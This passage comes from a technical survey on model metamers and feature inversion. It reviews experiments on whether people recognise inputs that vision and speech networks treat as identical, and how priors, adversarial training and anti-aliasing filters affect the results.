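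The most informative recent successor is *FeatInv* (2025), in which Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff froze an existing diffusion model and trained an add-on to steer it with a classifier's last activations that still have positions in the image. They tested the method on three image classifiers, with ten photographs from each of 1,000 classes. For comparison, they trained versions that received only the average of those activations over positions.

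| Classifier | Input to the generator | Cosine similarity | Same top label | Image quality (FID, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Full activations | 0.40 | 63% | 12.3 |
| ConvNeXt | Full activations | 0.61 | 76% | 7.1 |
| SwinV2 | Full activations | 0.57 | 81% | 11.6 |
| ResNet50 | Average | 0.09 | 22% | 26.4 |
| ConvNeXt | Average | 0.18 | 18% | 31.0 |
| SwinV2 | Average | 0.14 | 23% | 36.2 |

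Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images. Neukirch and colleagues consider the image quality acceptable even in the lower half of the table, where the activations hardly match. A generator can evidently make a plausible photograph that mostly fails to reconstruct its target.

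Even the upper half contains loose matches by the standard of the searches described earlier, since a cosine similarity of 0.61 implies a relative error of at least 79 per cent, whatever the overall size of the activations. The labels are not strong evidence of a close match either, because the diffusion model can often produce an image that gets the intended label from the class name alone. When Neukirch and colleagues gave it only a text prompt naming the class, ResNet50 assigned the intended label to 68 per cent of the images, compared with 63 per cent for images based on ResNet50's own activations.

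### Separating the stage from the prior

The problem gets worse in deeper layers because, according to *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026), a separately trained decoder has to synthesize more of the image as its input becomes more abstract. *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (2026) is an extreme case. It reconstructs 256-by-256-pixel images from only four register tokens, which are extra outputs of a vision network that do not belong to any position in the image. Whatever the tokens preserve about the scene, the decoder has to supply most of the fine detail.

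A detail that persists across random seeds, which set the starting noise, may still come from the prior. If nearly all grass in the training photographs is green, every sample will have green grass, even when the stage discards colour. After varying the seed, the experimenter therefore also has to change the detail in the input and check whether it changes in the reconstructions.

| Across random seeds | After a change to the input | Likely source of the detail |
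|---|---|---|
| It varies | Not needed | The prior |
| It persists | It changes accordingly | The stage |
| It persists | It stays as it was | The prior |

Bordes and colleagues also ran this second test. They changed the size of the object, removed the colour or altered the background, and sampled again. Images based on the backbone showed all three changes. Those based on the projector showed the change in size but not the loss of colour or the new background colour. This is better evidence about colour than a single convincing reconstruction, because the prior was the same before and after the change.

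The inference in the first row of the table is reliable only if the samples' activations closely match the target's. Otherwise, the stage may encode the detail but the generator may have failed to use it. For example, the samples based on averaged activations in the *FeatInv* study differ in content from the original, but with similarities below 0.2, we can infer almost nothing from this about what the average retains.

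Researchers can also hold the seed fixed and change the activations directly. Neukirch and colleagues reduced one component of ConvNeXt's activations to a quarter of its strength, generated images before and after with the same seed, and took the median pixel-by-pixel difference over five such pairs. For photographs of indigo buntings, one component mainly affected the sky, another the bird's head and breast, and a third the branches. Sharing the seed removes most of the random variation, but it doesn't guarantee a clean division between what the noise controls and what the features control. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses a similar method, in which the noise determines pose, layout and texture while the features determine the rest, and describes this split as an empirical finding that isn't guaranteed.

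For a linear system, the null space gives a stricter test of whether a detail comes from the prior. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) applies it to pictures that have lost resolution. It takes a detail, such as the condition of some buildings, and keeps only the part that the loss of resolution makes invisible. Almost all of that detail survived, and adding it to the picture gave another realistic picture with the same low-resolution version, so no decoder can determine from that version which picture is right. When the detail was the removal of a group of houses, the invisible part only blurred them. The low-resolution picture therefore shows that something is there, and any decoder consistent with it has to draw a similar structure. A deep stage has no single null space, but by the same reasoning, a detail belongs to the prior if it can be changed while the image stays realistic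 and the activations stay the same.

Comparisons between networks are safer than claims about a single network, provided the prior is the same for each. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) compared two related families of image encoders that differ only in their training objective. It found that training on image-based tasks preserved significantly more image information than training only to pair pictures with text. For sound, *How Much Audio Is Left In An Embedding?* (2026) uses one pretrained decoder design for all the encoders it compares and fine-tunes a copy for each. The copies still fill in missing detail, but they all start from the same prior.

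### Penalties on a standard network's metamers

Many networks produce unrecognisable metamers. Feather and colleagues tested whether a smoothness penalty could make them recognisable, using a standard AlexNet and Mahendran and Vedaldi's two penalties. They applied total variation at three strengths, each ten times the last, with the weakest for early stages and the strongest for late ones.

To give the penalties a good chance of working, they looked at a few examples and chose the norm penalty strength that seemed to help recognition most. They also added a condition with steps 16 times as long, because the images came out greyer than expected with the usual step size. Twenty people then tried to name the object in each image.

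The penalties made the metamers significantly more recognisable with both step sizes. The metamers were still less recognisable than those of an adversarially trained AlexNet, which had learned from inputs deliberately altered to mislead it, and far less recognisable than natural photographs. The penalties also tended to make the metamers match the target's activations less well. With the strongest total-variation penalty, only 2 of 400 metamers from the first stage passed the tests for a successful match, so the early stages needed weaker penalties.

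The experiment covers only one network and one old kind of prior. A diffusion model would produce far more recognisable pictures, but the poorer matches suggest that it would do so partly by matching the activations less closely, as in the *FeatInv* results.

### When the prior changes the verdict

Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, suspected that priors explained why some researchers had found human-like invariances in deep layers and others had not. They ran three searches on the same networks. The first used only the relative error, the second added a term that favoured natural-looking images, and the third added an adversarial term that favoured images that looked different from the target.

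For each network, they used 100 targets and started from random pixels. They counted a result as aligned with human perception if it looked closer to the target than to the starting noise. This test is lenient, since a faint resemblance to the target is enough. To avoid asking people about every image, they used LPIPS, a program that uses the early layers of an image classifier to estimate how different two images look. The table gives the percentage of aligned results for some of the networks, averaged over four versions of LPIPS. CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny images in ten classes.

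| Network and images | Training | No prior | Natural-looking | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Standard | 0 | 21 | 1 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 63 | 79 | 0 |
| InceptionV3, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 23 | 65 | 3 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 0 | 41 | 1 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Standard | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Adversarial | 51 | 46 | 14 |

Without a prior, the adversarially trained ResNet18 scores 40 percentage points higher than InceptionV3. The natural-looking search narrows that gap to 14 points and raises VGG16 from complete failure to a respectable score. With the adversarial search, nearly every network scores poorly, including the best ones. Nanda and colleagues recommend comparing networks without any prior, because the natural-looking search inflates their scores and the adversarial one hardly distinguishes between them.

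Some of these numbers depend heavily on how they were measured. The adversarial search tries to maximise LPIPS distance, and LPIPS is also used to score the result, so low scores are partly built in. People did not judge those images or the natural-looking ones. When three paid workers judged the images made without a prior, they chose the target for 99.5 per cent of those from the adversarially trained ResNet50, compared with 54 per cent for LPIPS. For the adversarially trained VGG16, the figures were 39 and 4 per cent, so replacing LPIPS with human judges changes its score about as much as changing the prior does. Scores also varied between versions of LPIPS. The 16 per cent for the standard ResNet50 has a standard deviation of 26.

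According to the appendix, the reported results for the natural-looking search come from matching the activations of randomly recoloured, rescaled and rotated versions of the image, rather than from the total-variation penalties described in the main text. This method was chosen because it gave the best-looking pictures. The study therefore shows that the choice of search can change the verdict, but it doesn't measure the effect of the penalties that Feather and colleagues tried.

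In a small demonstration, Nanda and colleagues used random noise as the target. The search, which used a prior favoring natural-looking images, failed to reconstruct it because the prior suppresses the fine detail that makes up noise. Using an unnatural target is an easy way to test how strongly a prior overrides the activations.

### Typical images and ignored differences

By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image given some activations depends on how common the image is as well as on whether it produces them. A search with a good prior takes both into account, so it shows what a typical image with these activations looks like. For a network that will only ever receive photographs, this may be more useful than a search without a prior, because a strange pattern that happens to match the activations might never occur in practice.

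Metamers generated without a prior show which differences between inputs the network itself does not represent. Feather and colleagues avoided priors in their main experiments because they wanted to test whether a model on its own has the invariances of human perception, and adding knowledge of natural images would "defeat the purpose". This seems right for judging a model of perception, since people might recognise a metamer made with a strong prior because of the prior rather than the model. Feather and colleagues also point out that in some domains, such as sound, it isn't obvious what prior to use.

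A search without a prior is still biased, because it tends to keep the noise it started from. A prior can also help expose a model's failures, because a search restricted to realistic pictures is more likely to find, for example, a realistic picture of a cat that produces nearly the same activations as a picture of a dog. Such a picture would be stronger evidence of a failure than any number of noise images with matching activations.

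*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* describes another way to obtain natural-looking, recognisable metamers from late layers, by matching one image to several networks at once. Each network excludes some of the strange patterns that would match the others, so together they have much of the effect of a prior. To the extent that the search succeeds, the resulting image is a metamer for all the networks, but it no longer shows what any one of them is invariant to on its own.

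## Do people recognise the inputs a network treats as the same?

Without a prior, the search can return any input with the right activations, however odd it looks. Feather and colleagues presented each metamer by itself and asked people which object or word it was. This is an easier test than the classical one, in which an observer is given both the metamer and its target and asked whether they differ.

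### Why not ask whether the two look identical?

People can tell two pictures apart by any difference preserved anywhere in their visual system, even if it is irrelevant to the task. A network trained only to name objects doesn't have to preserve most of these differences. Suppose it responds identically to a dog on a red carpet and the same dog on a blue carpet. The network fails the indistinguishability test because anyone can see that the carpets differ. But people would still say "dog" both times, since the carpet is irrelevant to naming the dog. Similarly, people can hear the difference between two speakers saying the same word, but a network trained to recognise words doesn't have to preserve it.

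Feather and colleagues therefore use a recognition test to check a more modest claim, that the network keeps everything people rely on to name the object. If it does, people should give a metamer the same name as its target, even if they notice other differences.

A network that fails this test would also fail the classical one, because someone who can't see the dog in a metamer can tell the metamer from a photograph of a dog. But a network can fail the classical test and still pass this one, as the carpets show.

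Asking people whether two pictures are the same still makes sense when the aim is to study the people. In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026), people see a scene and later a generated version of it, which counts as a metamer if they answer "same". The study tests what viewers extract from a scene and retain, so anything they noticed is relevant.

### Which overlaps count as passing

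Feather and colleagues explain the test using four sets of inputs: those people would put in the same category as the target, the few of those they could not tell from the target, those the network puts in the target's category, and the ones among them that produce the same activations as the target at the chosen stage. The table gives invented examples for a photograph of a dog on a red carpet.

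| Input | Same category for people | Metamer for people | Same category for the model | Metamer for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph of another dog | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The same dog on a blue carpet | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The photograph with an invisible change that alters the model's label | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A noise pattern with matching activations | No | No | Yes | Yes |

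A network passes if people put all its metamers in the target's category. People put the dog on the blue carpet in that category, but not the noise pattern.

The photograph with the invisible change is an adversarial example, which reveals a different fault. The recognition test cannot detect that fault because the altered photograph is not a metamer for the model. A network could label every such photograph correctly and still have the noise pattern among its metamers.

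Inputs that match at one stage of a network also match at the later stages, so the first stage whose metamers people fail to recognise indicates where the network starts to differ from human perception.

### The image experiments

Feather and colleagues took 400 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle, clock and truck. They generated a metamer of every photograph for each stage they tested.

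Each trial began with a cross in the middle of the screen for 300 milliseconds. A photograph or a metamer then appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by 300 milliseconds of pink noise to cut short the participant's processing of the image. The participant then clicked on one of 16 category icons. The networks normally classify images into 1,000 ImageNet classes, 231 of which belong to the 16 categories, so Feather and colleagues took the most probable of those 231 as the network's prediction.

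Each participant saw each of the 400 photographs only once, either unaltered or as a metamer from a single stage, so nobody could identify a metamer by remembering the original. The experimenters then gave the network the same metamers that each participant had seen, so differences between the image samples cannot explain a gap between people and the network.

The participants worked online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where some people click without paying attention. After 16 practice photographs with feedback, they completed a 12-trial demonstration that mixed photographs and metamers. To continue, they had to get at least 7 right, which was the lowest score among 16 people who had previously taken the same test in a laboratory. The main experiment also contained 16 catch trials that showed one of the icons, and Feather and colleagues excluded anyone who missed more than one. Of the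 417 people who took the demonstration, 341 passed and went on to the main experiment, and 270 of them met the catch-trial requirement.

Those 270 people were spread over 12 experiments, each with a target of 20 participants. Feather and colleagues based the target on a pilot study, which suggested that 18 people would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest difference they planned to analyse.

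In every experiment, participants identified the natural photographs about as well as, or better than, people in the laboratory, who got 88.8 per cent right. So the short exposure and the noise mask do not make objects hard to recognise on their own.

### The speech experiments

For sound, Feather and colleagues used 400 two-second clips of speech, each with a different word at its midpoint. Listeners had to type that word and could submit only words from a list of 793, with matching entries shown as they typed. Random guessing would be right about 0.13 per cent of the time, compared with 6.25 per cent for the images.

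Screening for the listening experiments was stricter than for the image experiments because it also had to ensure good sound. Of 377 people who took a headphone test, 224 passed, and 154 of these got through a demonstration and chose to continue. Feather and colleagues then excluded 8 for missing catch trials, 23 for leaving early and 3 for hearing loss. That left 120 people across six experiments.

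The first speech experiment tested two networks trained to recognise words. One has the ResNet50 design from the image experiments, and the other is a simpler network with nine stages. A fixed model of the cochlea first turns the sound into a cochleagram, a record of how the energy in each frequency channel changes over time, and each network takes this as its input.

### Recognition at successive stages

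The first image experiment had 22 participants and tested five networks trained on ImageNet. At the time, these ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th on Brain-Score, a benchmark of similarity to primate vision, so most were leading candidates for a model of the visual system.

People could generally recognise metamers from the networks' early stages, which still look much like the original photographs. People's accuracy fell at later stages and was close to chance at the last ones. The networks recognised metamers from every stage as well as they recognised the originals.

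The networks scored high because Feather and colleagues kept only metamers that the network gave the same label as their targets, so the new finding is the decline in people's scores. For each of these five networks and five more in a second experiment, the gap between people and the network varied significantly with the stage.

Most metamers from the late stages look like noise, but they might still retain a hint of the object, which would lead people to mistake dogs for cats more often than for trucks. Feather and colleagues tested this by splitting the participants in half and comparing how often each half chose each answer for each category. If a hint remained, the two halves should have made similar mistakes. The researchers found no reliable pattern for the late stages, although with only about 20 people in an experiment, this test could have missed a weak one.

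The speech experiment, with 20 listeners, had the same outcome. Recognition dropped markedly at the late stages of both networks, and the metamers from those stages sound like noise. This helps confirm the finding because the networks handle a different sense and learned a different task.

Feather and colleagues first reported in 2019 that people recognised metamers from the early layers of image and speech networks but not those from the deeper layers. The 2023 study got the same result online with different images and clips, so the result does not depend on one set of stimuli or on testing people in the laboratory. Jenelle Feather and Josh McDermott worked on both studies, however, so the second is not an independent replication.

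### Training with labels

One possible cause is that the networks learned from labels, whereas people learn to see largely without them. A network that only has to output "dog" can use any feature that separates the dogs in its training set from everything else, and ignore other features.

Feather and colleagues compared each of four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, with a network of the same design that had learned from labels. Three of the self-supervised networks used the ResNet50 design and one used a modified AlexNet. The ResNet50 comparison had 21 participants and the AlexNet comparison had 23.

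At the final stages, people again recognised the self-supervised networks' metamers at rates close to chance. At intermediate stages, some of these networks produced more recognisable metamers than their counterparts trained with labels, and the difference was statistically significant for both designs. Self-supervised training therefore has some effect on which inputs a network treats as the same, but even the more recognisable intermediate metamers bore little resemblance to their targets.

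The result is striking because self-supervised training explicitly teaches a network to be invariant to changes such as cropping, which people can also ignore when naming an object. Evidently a network can learn these invariances and still have many others that people lack. Feather and colleagues suggest that the cause may be something supervised and self-supervised training share. For instance, many different functions fit the same training images equally well but can respond very differently to inputs unlike those images.

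Two older models that do not classify anything also produced metamers that became hard to recognise: HMAX, a model of the visual system, and a bank of filters that measures how sound energy varies over time and frequency. The filter bank's averages over time do not preserve enough to make speech recognisable, just as the averages in McDermott and Simoncelli's texture model failed to reproduce a speaking voice.

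### A preference for texture

Image networks tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape. Such a network may classify a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. If the late stages of a network keep mainly texture, metamers generated from those stages might lack the outlines that people need to recognise the object.

Training on Stylized ImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs redrawn in various artistic styles, reduces a network's bias towards texture. The restyling makes texture a poor predictor of the label, so the network has to rely on shape. Feather and colleagues made metamers from a ResNet50 and an AlexNet trained this way and showed them to 21 people.

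Metamers of the networks trained to reduce texture bias were about as hard to recognise as those of the ordinary networks. The difference between the two kinds of training did not vary significantly with the stage for either design (P = 0.98 for ResNet50 and 0.49 for AlexNet). Texture bias clearly isn't the main reason the metamers are hard to recognise, though a test on 21 people cannot exclude a small benefit from reducing it.

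### Too little training data

Networks trained on many more photographs than the roughly 1.3 million in ImageNet's standard training set might have fewer strange invariances. Several such networks became available by the later stages of the project, and Feather and colleagues tested whether 21 people could recognise metamers generated from five of them.

The five models came from three lines of work. One was CLIP, which learns by matching images with their captions. Another trained image classifiers on around a billion images, most without carefully checked labels. The third trained vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let every patch influence every other. People's recognition of metamers from the models' last stages again fell to near chance.

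Networks trained on very large image collections are better at recognising unusual images, such as line drawings and silhouettes. Feather and colleagues studied 26 networks, including some trained on such collections, and found no significant correlation between this ability and how recognisable the networks' final-stage metamers were to people (−0.16 on one benchmark and −0.17 on another). A network can therefore get better at recognising unusual images without its metamers becoming more recognisable to people.

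### Poor optimisation

If the search stopped too soon, it could leave noise in the image that a closer match would have removed. This is unlikely, because in the checks described earlier, the quality of the match did not predict which metamers people recognised.

Feather and colleagues also tried other optimisation procedures. These had some effect on how the metamers looked, but people still recognised few of them. Starting from different noise samples still produced noise-like images.

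The search also samples the matching set unevenly. This does not invalidate a failure, since one unrecognisable metamer is enough for a network to fail, but it can bias comparisons between networks. If the search reaches one network's unrecognisable metamers more easily than another's, the first network will look worse even if both have equally many.

### Guessing among 16 options

Feather and colleagues warn that the choice of 16 categories inflates the scores. If people recognise 40 per cent of the metamers and guess at random for the rest, they will get one in 16 of those guesses right on average, which raises their score to 43.75 per cent.

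Partial information can also raise scores without the participant recognising the object. If a metamer shows only that the object is some four-legged animal, the participant can narrow the choice to bear, cat, dog and elephant. A guess among these four is right 25 per cent of the time, which is four times the chance level. Without a list to choose from, the participant might name none of these objects correctly.

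The inflation does not weaken the main result, because accuracy near chance cannot have been inflated much. It matters more for networks with middling scores, such as those whose training was changed to make their metamers more recognisable. The speech test is much less affected, because even a listener who could narrow the 793 words down to 50 would guess correctly only 2 per cent of the time.

### Tests on newer networks

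The 2023 experiments used networks published up to 2022, of which CLIP is the closest to a vision-language model. Some later work has taken the method in other directions. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), for example, applies it to networks that process graphs. Three studies from 2025 are relevant to whether the result for images still holds, but none repeats the full test with people on recent networks.

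Lukas and colleagues cover the widest range of designs, including the more modern convolutional network ConvNeXt and four kinds of vision transformer. They confirm that metamers made from a late stage of a single network are unrecognisable, with examples from 80 per cent of the way through VGG19 and the vision transformer ViT-B. Matching several convolutional networks at once gave much more recognisable images.

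Lukas and colleagues' recognition scores come from about 25 other networks, not from people. They describe some of the images as recognisable to humans but report no experiment to support this. They also note that small changes can cause networks to misclassify images that people still identify easily, so the scores may be too low for some metamers. Feather and colleagues found that informal viewing revealed the largest effects but did not reliably predict experimental results, which is a reason to want human data here too.

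In *Training convolutional neural networks with blurry images* (Jeon, Parde and Tong, 2025), observers classified metamers made from the final convolutional layer of ordinary networks and of networks with additional training on blurred pictures. They recognised the ordinary networks' metamers less accurately in every condition. This supports using the test to compare networks, but the conference abstract gives no accuracies, so it is unclear whether accuracy on the ordinary networks' metamers was close to chance.

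*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) matches the response of only one unit in the network's last layer, such as the one that responds to cups. The search starts from random inputs to an image generator. It looks for images that keep the unit's response close to its response to a reference image, while making the activations at an earlier stage as different as possible from those the reference produces. The reference is an artificial image designed to excite the unit strongly.

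The stage at which the search pushes the activations apart determines what changes in the image. In ResNet50, differences in the pixels themselves were mostly in brightness and contrast. Pushing activations apart at a middle stage changed the texture, and doing so at a deep stage changed the pose. Twenty-five people then classified the resulting images by choosing among 12 categories.

Images from an ordinary ResNet50 became easier to interpret when the search pushed the activations apart at deeper stages, while those from an adversarially trained ResNet50 became harder to interpret. The adversarially trained network's images were more recognisable overall, as Feather and colleagues had found, but by less at the deeper stages.

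The improvement for the ordinary network is compatible with the decline that Feather and colleagues found. Feather and colleagues varied the stage at which the activations had to match, whereas Tausani and colleagues always matched a unit and varied the stage at which the activations had to differ. The newer search also uses a generator trained on natural images, which acts as a prior, and its matches are loose. In a test on the adversarially trained network, with differences measured in pixels, the unit's response to the new images was on average 34 per cent lower than to the reference. Many of these images would probably not qualify as metamers by the 2023 criteria, but they suggest that whether people can recognise a network's invariances depends on which invariances the search is designed to find.

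## Training and design changes that alter a network's metamers

Self-supervised training, a weaker preference for texture and larger collections of photographs all left late-stage metamers close to unrecognisable. Feather and colleagues made them more recognisable with two changes that engineers had developed for other reasons: adversarial training, which defends a network against inputs designed to fool it, and a filter that stops fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns.

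### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training creates adversarial examples throughout training by altering photographs in ways that people don't notice, and teaches the network to label them correctly. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet50 this way in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. The procedure for each training photograph is as follows.

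1. Make a small random change to the pixels.
2. Compute the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the pixels, and move the image by a step of length 0.5 in the direction that makes the network's answer worse.
3. If the total change is now longer than 3, scale it back to 3. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the image has taken seven steps.
4. Adjust the network's weights so that it gives the altered image the original label.

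Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss(*x*, *y*), where *x* is a photograph and *y* its label. Adversarial training instead minimises the average of

max loss(*x* + *δ*, *y*), over all changes *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ 3.

This is the loss for the worst change within the limit, which the seven steps only approximate. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, a change of length 3 spread evenly over all the values alters each by about 0.008, or two of the 256 levels in an 8-bit image.

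The training makes the network less accurate on ordinary photographs. Engstrom and colleagues' robust ResNet50 labelled 57.9 per cent of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.1 per cent for the standard one. But it labelled 35.2 per cent of adversarial examples correctly, compared with 0.1 per cent for the standard network.

### Why robustness need not help

Adversarial training reduces a network's sensitivity to changes that people ignore. Unrecognisable metamers come from the opposite fault, insensitivity to differences that people notice, and correcting one fault need not correct the other.

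Suppose a unit outputs 10*x*₁ and ignores *x*₂, while people respond to both. A change of 0.1 in *x*₁ changes the output by 1. If training reduces the weight from 10 to 1, the same change alters the output by only 0.1, so the unit is more robust. But it still ignores *x*₂, so its metamers are unchanged. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that a linear classifier's robustness and invariance can vary independently, because robustness depends on the largest singular value of its matrix, while invariance depends on the smallest one and the null space.

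Robustness can even come from discarding too much of the input. A network that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust, and all inputs are metamers for it. Jacobsen and colleagues also describe a classifier of handwritten digits that first turns every pixel fully black or fully white, depending on whether its value is above 0.5. Most pixels in these images are already near one extreme, so small changes rarely affect the result. But a one and a four can become identical if the strokes that distinguish them are faint enough to disappear.

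The same problem affected trained networks. Jacobsen and colleagues altered digits by at most 0.3 per pixel, trying to change what people saw without changing the networks' answers. The alterations changed people's answers for 21 per cent of the digits. On those digits, networks trained to be robust agreed with people less than 5 per cent of the time. These networks were more vulnerable to such changes than ordinary networks.

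*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) argues that this is unavoidable when a network is trained to be robust to large changes and their size is measured in a way that doesn't fit human perception. However, the argument concerns the network's classifications, not its feature layers, so it doesn't predict whether metamers from those layers will become more or less recognisable.

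### Inverting a robust network

Engstrom and colleagues started from noise or an unrelated photograph and adjusted it to match a target image's activations in the second-to-last layer. With the standard network, the result often still looked like the starting image, even when its activations nearly matched the target's. With the robust network, it looked like the target from every starting point they show. The same was true for target photographs from classes absent from the training set and for artificial patterns.

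They then limited how far the search could move from the starting photograph. A small limit was enough to bring the standard network's activations close to the target's, but the robust network needed a limit much larger than the perturbations used in training.

Robustness partly explains why a network's metamers are recognisable. An image that still looks like a dog but has the activations of a truck is both an adversarial example and an unrecognisable metamer of the truck. If small changes to an image hardly affect the activations, no such image can exist close to the photograph of the dog, so the search has to move further away. But robustness alone doesn't explain why the search ends at something that looks like the truck rather than a meaningless pattern.

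Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training as a prior on the features a network learns. They argue that because people ignore adversarial perturbations, a network that has to ignore them will tend to use features more like people's. Unlike a smoothness penalty, this prior acts during training and doesn't change the search for matching images, so the images found still show the network's own invariances. Engstrom and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye, and Feather and colleagues later measured it with the recognition test.

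### What people recognised

Feather and colleagues generated metamers from five adversarially trained versions of ResNet50 and AlexNet, which differed in the size and type of perturbation used in training. They tested twenty people on each architecture. People recognised the metamers of all five versions significantly more often than those of the standard network. They still failed to recognise some metamers from late stages, even though guessing among 16 categories inflates the scores.

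As a control, Feather and colleagues trained networks on perturbations of the same size in random directions, which did not give the same benefit as adversarial training. The final-stage metamers of one AlexNet trained this way were no more recognisable than chance. The final-stage metamers of an adversarially trained AlexNet were about as recognisable as third-stage metamers from the network trained on random perturbations.

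Training on random perturbations has only a weak effect on a network because its input has so many values. In an image with 150,528 values, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one that would harm the network most. Typically only about 1/388 of a random perturbation's length lies in that direction, so a random change of length 3 moves the image only about 0.008 along it.

For the speech networks, Feather and colleagues added perturbations either to the sound wave or to the cochleagram computed from it. With sound-wave perturbations, four of the five networks had significantly more recognisable metamers than the standard network of the same design, and the fifth showed no significant difference (P = 0.59). Perturbing the cochleagram made metamers more recognisable for both designs, and significantly more so than perturbing the sound wave. Random perturbations again did not give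 the same benefit.

Feather and colleagues suggest that training against perturbations at an intermediate stage may sometimes work better than perturbing the input. One possible reason is that equal changes to a cochleagram differ less in audibility than equal changes to a sound wave, but the experiment did not test this. The two kinds of perturbation also have different units, so their sizes cannot be matched directly.

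### Preventing aliasing

Many networks reduce the resolution of their feature maps by, for example, keeping only every second value. This causes aliasing, in which a pattern too fine for the new resolution appears as a coarser pattern absent from the original. According to the sampling theorem, a standard result in signal processing, a network can avoid aliasing by using a low-pass filter to remove the detail that is too fine before it discards values. The table uses the simplest such filter, which averages each value with its right-hand neighbour.

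| Input | Every second value | Every second value after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Without the filter, fine stripes are a metamer of solid white, and moving them by one pixel makes them a metamer of solid black. With the filter, both sets of stripes are metamers of an even grey, which is also how fine stripes look to a person from far enough away. The filter still discards information, but the loss is closer to what people miss.

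Feather and colleagues compared LowpassAlexNet, an AlexNet with such filters, with VOneAlexNet, whose first stage imitates the primary visual cortex. VOneAlexNet has fixed filters for oriented patterns, and its designers added noise to their responses during training. Both networks were more robust to adversarial examples than a standard AlexNet, with no significant difference between the two, but 20 people found LowpassAlexNet's metamers much easier to recognise than VOneAlexNet's. Networks that are about equally robust can therefore vary widely in which changes to an input they ignore.

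LowpassAlexNet's metamers improved mostly at the intermediate stages and little at the final stage. The filter evidently removes one source of strange invariances but leaves others, which the later layers introduce.

### What recognisability does not track

If robustness itself made metamers recognisable, more robust networks should have more recognisable ones. Feather and colleagues compared the recognisability of their networks' metamers with robustness and several other measures. The P values for brain responses are corrected for multiple tests.

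| Measure | Networks | Correlation with recognisability | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness, all image networks | 26 | 0.73 | < 0.001 |
| Adversarial robustness, all speech networks | 17 | 0.63 | 0.004 |
| Adversarial robustness, only adversarially trained image networks | 25 | 0.31 | 0.099 |
| Accuracy on unusual images, two benchmarks | 26 | −0.16 and −0.17 | 0.227 and 0.215 |
| Prediction of responses across the auditory cortex | 17 | −0.06 | 1.0 |
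| Prediction of responses in a speech region | 17 | 0.58 | 0.08 |

The correlation of 0.73 mostly reflects a difference between two groups. Adversarially trained networks are more robust and have more recognisable metamers than the others, which produces a strong correlation even if the two measures are unrelated within each group. Among adversarially trained networks alone, the correlation falls to 0.31. With 25 networks, it must reach about 0.4 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so a moderate relationship remains possible, but robustness explains much less than you would expect from the first row.

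To compare image networks with the brain, Feather and colleagues used Brain-Score, which measures how well a network's activations predict neural responses in four macaque visual areas. For each area, they took the stage that predicted it best and checked how recognisable that stage's metamers were. Recognisability correlated modestly with the brain scores for two areas, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, but no correlation was significant after correction. The brain scores were also similar across networks, which makes any relationship hard to detect.

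Researchers used speech networks to predict the brain-scan responses of eight people to 165 natural sounds. Based on 17 networks, the correlation in the speech region is too large to dismiss, although it is below the 0.78 maximum that measurement noise would allow.

A network can predict brain responses well and still have unrecognisable metamers because the two tests use different inputs. The brain tests fit a weighted sum of the network's activations to responses to ordinary stimuli. If two features always occur together in natural sounds, a network that detects only one of them can predict the response to both, but a metamer may contain one without the other.

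### A newer test of robust classifiers

More recent evidence also separates robustness from human-like perception, though without using metamers. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, the first classifier called one picture a lion and the second called it a container ship. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

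The four classifiers used to make the pictures agreed with people on 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of trials when they were in the disagreeing pair. The design makes the average about 50 per cent, since whichever label a person chooses, one classifier agrees and the other disagrees. The scores are therefore useful only for comparing the classifiers, and none of the four did clearly better than the others.

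A stronger result comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. Reznik and colleagues chose pictures that are difficult for robust classifiers, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary photographs.

### Robust features and peripheral vision

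Metamers of robust networks often keep an object's overall layout but distort its local texture, as do metamers of pooling models of peripheral vision. In *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, Harrington and Deza (2022) examined whether the resemblance extends beyond this. They generated images to match about 900 photographs in Engstrom and colleagues' robust and standard networks. They also made "texforms", images that match texture statistics within local regions.

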